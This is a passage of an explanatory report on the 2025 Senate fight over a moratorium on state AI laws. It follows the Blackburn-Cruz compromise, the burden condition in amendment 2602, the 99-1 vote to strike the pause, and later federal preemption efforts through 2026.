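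The most widely repeated phrase was "AI amnesty", used for the pause by Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the conservative advocacy group the Article III Project. He meant that Congress would be excusing the largest technology companies in advance for harming children, copying creative work and silencing conservatives. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that many on the right already believed social media companies had stifled their speech during the COVID-19 pandemic, and saw no reason to trust the same industry with AI. "Amnesty" overstates what the pause would have done, since general laws would still have applied, but it is a fairer description of the effect on state laws written specifically for AI.

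### The call-in campaign of June 30

On Monday, June 30, most people following the bill thought the issue was settled, because Blackburn had agreed to the five-year compromise over the weekend. At 8 a.m. Davis phoned Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide whose show, *War Room*, urges its audience to press Republican politicians, and asked to take over the show's first hour. Bannon disliked the moratorium but had other parts of the bill to campaign on, and he asked whether things had really reached that stage. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original". *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's report for The Verge, bases its account of the day largely on what the two men told her.

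Davis, Bannon and their guests spent hours telling viewers to call their senators. As soon as Davis went off the air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn, promised her his audience's support and told her, "don't think you have to compromise". By 2 p.m. technology industry lobbyists were hearing that she would move to strike the provision. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that she had abandoned the deal. A Republican aide told reporters that she had not, but two hours later she confirmed that she had.

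Davis also lobbied the White House. Trump had reportedly approved the compromise, and supporters of the pause hoped he would endorse it publicly, which would have made it hard for loyal Republicans to vote against it. AP reports that Davis texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral despite what Davis described as heavy pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Trump was rumored to be planning a statement at 1 a.m., but he made none, and by about 4 a.m. the remaining Republican senators had stopped defending the provision.

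Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their home-state senators a total of 9,000 times. If he was right, that averages about 90 contacts per senator, which seems too few to change a whole party's position. The approaches to Blackburn and Trump probably mattered more.

Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists gave Bannon and Davis all the credit. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, largely agreed. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her to back out. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* adds that advocacy groups spent the same Monday sending Senate leaders a legal analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which suggested that the compromise might not protect what Blackburn wanted it to. Republicans had also heard from 17 of their party's governors three days earlier, so it is hard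 to credit any one of these efforts with the result.

### Democrats and AI-safety groups

Most Senate Democrats opposed the provision from the start, and Cantwell and Markey both planned amendments against it. California House Democrats (2025) sent the Senate a letter opposing the House-passed text on June 5. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that Elizabeth Warren attacked the provision the same week as Greene, who said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

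Groups worried about advanced AI aimed much of their effort at conservatives. The Texas Tribune reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned advertisements for Fox News and Newsmax viewers quoting conservative politicians, including Cruz, on the danger of superhuman AI "going rogue". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told the paper that if the federal government did nothing while the states were barred from acting, Congress would in effect have decided to put innovation ahead of everything else.

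Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay in early June. He argued that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing this fast, and asked Congress for a federal standard requiring the leading developers to disclose how they test their models and manage the risks.

### What the polls asked

Two polls taken before the vote found clear majorities against the moratorium, and groups that opposed it had sponsored both.

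Common Sense Media commissioned the first poll from Echelon Insights and published it on May 29. Of 1,022 voters, 59 percent opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) also reports that 81 percent agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". This figure deserves less weight because the statement is the opponents' argument, which is easy to agree with when the other side isn't presented.

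The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that had criticized the provision, commissioned a YouGov survey that asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 more plainly whether they supported or opposed legislation in Congress that "would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The June 18 results were 55 percent opposed, 18 percent in favor and 27 percent not sure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points.

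The question did not mention China, the patchwork of state laws, the choice that the Senate text gave each state, or a pause that would end once Congress passed a national law. The two polls are good evidence that a flat ten-year ban was unpopular, including among Republicans, but they provide little evidence of what people thought of the narrower versions.

### No federal law in its place

Nearly all the opponents agreed that the moratorium would make the states stop regulating AI with no federal law ready to replace theirs. Blackburn said on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass laws on children's safety online and on copyright. "But you know who has passed it?" she asked. "The states."

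Supporters replied that the pause would lead Congress to a national framework. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that it would "give Congress time to develop a unified federal framework", and Rinehart had argued that it would take away members' excuse for delay. Congress's record on privacy gives reason for doubt. States have passed their own privacy laws and industry has complained about the patchwork, but Congress has still not agreed on a national law, partly because members disagree about whether it should override state laws. Cruz's pause also contained nothing to make Congress act. Unlike the moratorium TechNet had proposed, it would have run for its full term regardless.

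The opponents disagreed about what a federal law should do. Blackburn would let Congress override state laws once it had passed her Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on voices and likenesses, and a privacy law. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "room for a debate" on overriding a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework. Paxton wanted to limit federal rules to national security and interstate commerce and leave the rest to the states. Consumer groups generally want a federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, which would leave the patchwork of state laws in place.

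Heritage's position differed most from those of the moratorium's other opponents. Cochrane proposed that Congress block only state bills modeled on California's and Colorado's approach, which he thought especially harmful to small developers. Colorado's law is meant to prevent discrimination, and the ACLU opposed the moratorium to keep protections of that kind.

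## The five-year compromise, its collapse and the vote

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a version of the pause that was supposed to spare the state laws she cared about most, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act and laws protecting children. Their agreement became amendment 2602, which would have replaced the ten-year pause in Section 40012 of the Senate bill with a five-year pause and a longer list of exemptions. As before, only states that took a share of the new $500 million would have had to comply.

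### What amendment 2602 exempted

The Congressional Record prints the amendment in full. The five-year pause would have started the day the bill became law and ended in the summer of 2030, shortly before the new broadband money expired that September.

The tests for exemption were much like those in the House text, but a law no longer had to pass all of them. It had to either make AI easier to deploy or impose no substantive requirement on AI, such as civil liability, beyond those in federal law or a generally applicable law. The limits on fees applied in both cases.

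Blackburn's gains were in the exemption for generally applicable laws, which now listed as examples laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity (a person's control over the commercial use of their identity), and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also mentioned common law. The burden condition followed the examples and required that the law be one that "may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI systems in order to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes.

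Unlike the House bill, the amendment had no separate exemption for criminal provisions. Whether a state ban on AI-generated child abuse images was exempt would therefore have depended on the list and the burden condition. This makes Paxton's warning about such laws easier to defend as a criticism of the amendment than of the House bill.

### The ELVIS Act and the burden condition

If Tennessee had taken some of the new money and then tried to enforce the ELVIS Act against a company whose software imitates singers, the company would have argued that the act regulates AI. Bullock and Arnold thought that laws of this kind "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs", so Tennessee would have needed an exemption. Because the act imposes liability on AI companies and does not make AI easier to deploy, the state would have had to show that it was a generally applicable law. The list of such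 laws included those protecting a person's voice, so the act looks safe so far.

Bullock and Arnold expected the act to fail the burden condition. AI companies would bear almost the whole cost of complying, which looks like a disproportionate burden on AI.

Tennessee might have argued that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, common law. Bullock and Arnold doubted this because a comma separates the condition from the list, which suggests that it applies to every item. They also argued that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a condition on common law alone would have had little effect. They concluded that the compromise would most likely not have protected the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. A court might eventually have disagreed, but companies would still have had good reason to sue.

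The state had another possible reply, which depended on the meaning of "disproportionate". If a court compared the burden on AI companies with the burden on everyone else, the act would probably have failed. But the condition ends with a reference to the law's "broader underlying purposes", so a court might instead have asked whether the burden was out of proportion to the goal of protecting singers. A ban on unauthorized imitation could have passed that test. The amendment did not specify which comparison to make.

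The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* gives a more relaxed reading. On this view, the new examples only confirmed that the pause had never covered general laws, and the greater danger was that states would "find creative ways to contort" the exemption and keep regulating AI under another name. That worry about the exemption as a whole is reasonable, but it does not explain the purpose of the burden condition. If the drafters had wanted to protect voice and likeness laws however much they burdened AI companies, they could have ended the sentence after the list. Bullock and Arnold's reading is more convincing for that reason.

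They also thought the condition might take away protection that the previous draft had given. Facial recognition and data protection laws could reasonably be called generally applicable, but they could now lose their exemption if they burdened AI more than other technology. The compromise may therefore have widened the reach of the pause, even though it halved its length.

Cantwell's objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* varied in strength. She pointed out that many state privacy laws, including Tennessee's, let people opt out of automated profiling, and that the pause would have stopped states from enforcing those provisions against AI systems. This was a serious problem for a compromise designed around Tennessee. She also thought the pause would block old robocall laws, such as one Arkansas passed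 in 1981. But an automated decision system was defined as one that influences or replaces a human decision, and a machine that only dials numbers hardly fits that definition. She also claimed that the amendment required states and parents to prove that a law's burden was acceptable, but it did not specify who had to prove this.

### Why Blackburn's vote mattered

Democrats held 47 seats, counting the independents who caucused with them. If all 47 voted to strike the pause and only three Republicans joined them, the vote would tie 50–50 and the pause would stay, so Axios put the number of Republicans needed at four.

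Perrigo and Chow (2025) reported in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* that Hawley and Paul already opposed the pause. Susan Collins of Maine was another early defector, according to techyes' *Senate drops AI moratorium budget bill*. Blackburn would be the fourth, turning a tie into a 51–49 vote to strike the pause. The same four could also have defeated amendment 2602 by leaving it with 49 votes, so Cruz needed Blackburn whichever text came to a vote.

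Ties were a real possibility that night, when three amendments failed 50–50 within about five hours (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025). One was Mark Warner's amendment on aviation safety, which every Democrat and three Republicans supported. Another, from Chris Van Hollen, would have removed funding for the White House budget office from the bill, and Collins, Paul and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska voted for it.

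Blackburn may not have decided the matter alone. Ron Johnson had also objected to a federal standard, and if he had voted to strike the pause, her support might not have saved it. Nobody published a full count of how Republicans intended to vote. Cruz said his deal would have passed easily. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media and opposed the deal, said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Both men had motives for saying so, Cruz to blame Blackburn and Steyer to make the victory look larger, but they agree that the outcome was open on Monday.

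### From the deal to the vote

Bullock and Arnold published their analysis shortly before 10 p.m. on Sunday. On Monday, Common Sense Media complained that the two senators had written the new language without consulting it, and a coalition of more than 130 groups argued that laws written to deal with AI "burden AI systems by design". Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee circulated these statements as Cantwell and Markey filed their amendment to remove the provision.

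Bannon's audience spent Monday phoning senators, and by that night Blackburn had withdrawn from the deal. She thanked Cruz but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". When Axios asked whether she was negotiating further changes, her spokesperson said she now wanted the whole provision out. Cruz had not given up. "The night is young," he told Punchbowl News, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

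Blackburn then joined Cantwell in offering amendment 2814. Its only instruction was "Strike section 40012."

By then the Senate was deep into its vote-a-rama, the long series of amendment votes, with almost no debate, before final passage of a reconciliation bill. Cruz rose at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday and said that "a few hours ago, we had an agreement" and that Trump had praised it when they spoke the night before. He said the agreement had protected children and artists, but "outside interests" had opposed it. He named China, Gavin Newsom, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass, the New York mayoral candidate Zohran Mamdani, whom he called "Comrade", and Randi Weingarten, who led the American Federation of Teachers. He also named "transgender groups" and left-wing groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI". Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators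 who had opposed the pause.

He was plainly complaining about Blackburn when he said, "In this body, your word is your currency," and added that "the other side backed out." He also acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". He withdrew amendment 2602 and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted.

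Blackburn's reply was milder. She thanked Cruz again and said there had been "problems with the language". She mainly argued that the Senate had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had acted. She named the COPIED Act, on tracing AI-generated content and protecting creators' work, as one of the bills the Senate had failed to pass. Then she asked for a recorded vote.

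Because Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, section 40012 still contained the ten-year pause when senators voted, and they never voted on the five-year version. Blackburn's amendment to remove the pause also removed the $500 million in the same section. Voting on roll call 363 opened at 4:09 a.m., and by 4:24 the result was 99 to 1 for the amendment. The Washington Times (2025) pointed out that Cruz voted to strike his own proposal.

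Later that day the Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

### The one senator who voted no

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the pause. A person with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that it may have been a mistake, which is plausible for a vote taken after 4 a.m. Another explanation was that Tillis, who opposed the whole bill, was voting against every amendment on principle, but the press gallery's log is evidence against this. Less than three hours earlier, every Republican had voted to waive the budget rules so that the Senate could consider John Kennedy's amendment on teachers. That was a procedural vote, but a senator determined to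 block all amendments would presumably have opposed it.

The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* follows its account of Tillis's vote with his remark that he now had "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit". Tillis said this about his decision to retire, on the Sunday before the vote. He does not appear to have publicly confirmed any of these explanations.

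### What 99–1 measures

Opponents of the pause read the result as a rejection of preemption itself. Markey said it sent "a clear message that Congress will not sell out our kids". Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, saw "massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok". Cantwell was more careful, saying in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that Congress could not "run over good state consumer protection laws" but could now work on a federal framework.

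Senator Marsha Blackburn's objection was narrower than Markey's. In her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she said the states should not be blocked "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation", which left room for preemption later.

Neither reading explains the size of the majority. Cruz had spent two months leading the campaign for the pause, yet he voted to remove it. So did every other Republican who had been ready to support his compromise on Sunday, except perhaps Tillis. They had little to gain from going on record for an unpopular provision that was about to lose. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had supported the pause, said afterwards that Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite their side before final passage. Cruz's proposal of a voice vote supports this. Blackburn did not accept the proposal,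 but it would also have removed the pause, without a recorded count.

The margin is therefore very weak evidence of how many senators opposed the pause on its merits. At least four Republicans were probably ready to strike it, and once the rest knew that, they joined the winning side. CalMatters (2025) called the Republican revolt a "small rebellion" that was enough because the party's majority was so slim.

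### Later attempts at preemption

Cruz soon threatened to bring the measure back, according to Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation*. In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. The House leaders dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected. The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so some Democrats would have had to accept it. This second failure suggests that preemption without federal rules was itself unpopular, and that the dispute over one clause was not the only reason the pause had failed.

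Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and, as far as federal law allowed, to deny those states BEAD money left over after they had paid for their networks. The order was weaker than section 40012 because an executive order cannot itself override a state law. But it used the older broadband money as leverage, which Cantwell had feared Cruz's pause would do and Cruz had denied. The order also called for a legislative proposal on preemption that would leave state child-safety laws alone.

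Blackburn announced her own plan for a single set of federal rules that month, which included protections for children and artists. The plan was consistent with what she had said in July, and it suggests that she did not oppose preemption, even though she had led the vote against the pause.

By 2026 the main proposals in Congress paired preemption with duties on AI companies. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill with two more members of each party. For three years, the bill would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Utah's disclosure rule governs use, so it would probably survive. Developers with more than $500 million in annual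 revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and breaking the safety rules could cost them up to $1 million a day.

This addressed the complaint that Congress was offering nothing in place of state laws, but it did not satisfy the groups that had complained. Brad Carson, who in 2025 had seen room for debate about targeted preemption, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify the authority it took from the states.

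In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. All three had voted to strike the pause. Their proposal would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

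These talks are the best evidence that the 99–1 vote was not a rejection of all preemption. They also show how far Cruz had moved since May 2025, when he invited Altman to condemn a system of prior approval. He was now discussing a federal power to stop a model's release. The preemption under discussion was also much narrower, and would not affect the ELVIS Act if it stayed limited to catastrophic risks.

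The senators had still not published a text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz had already canceled one markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the November election and added, "I'm frustrated by that."
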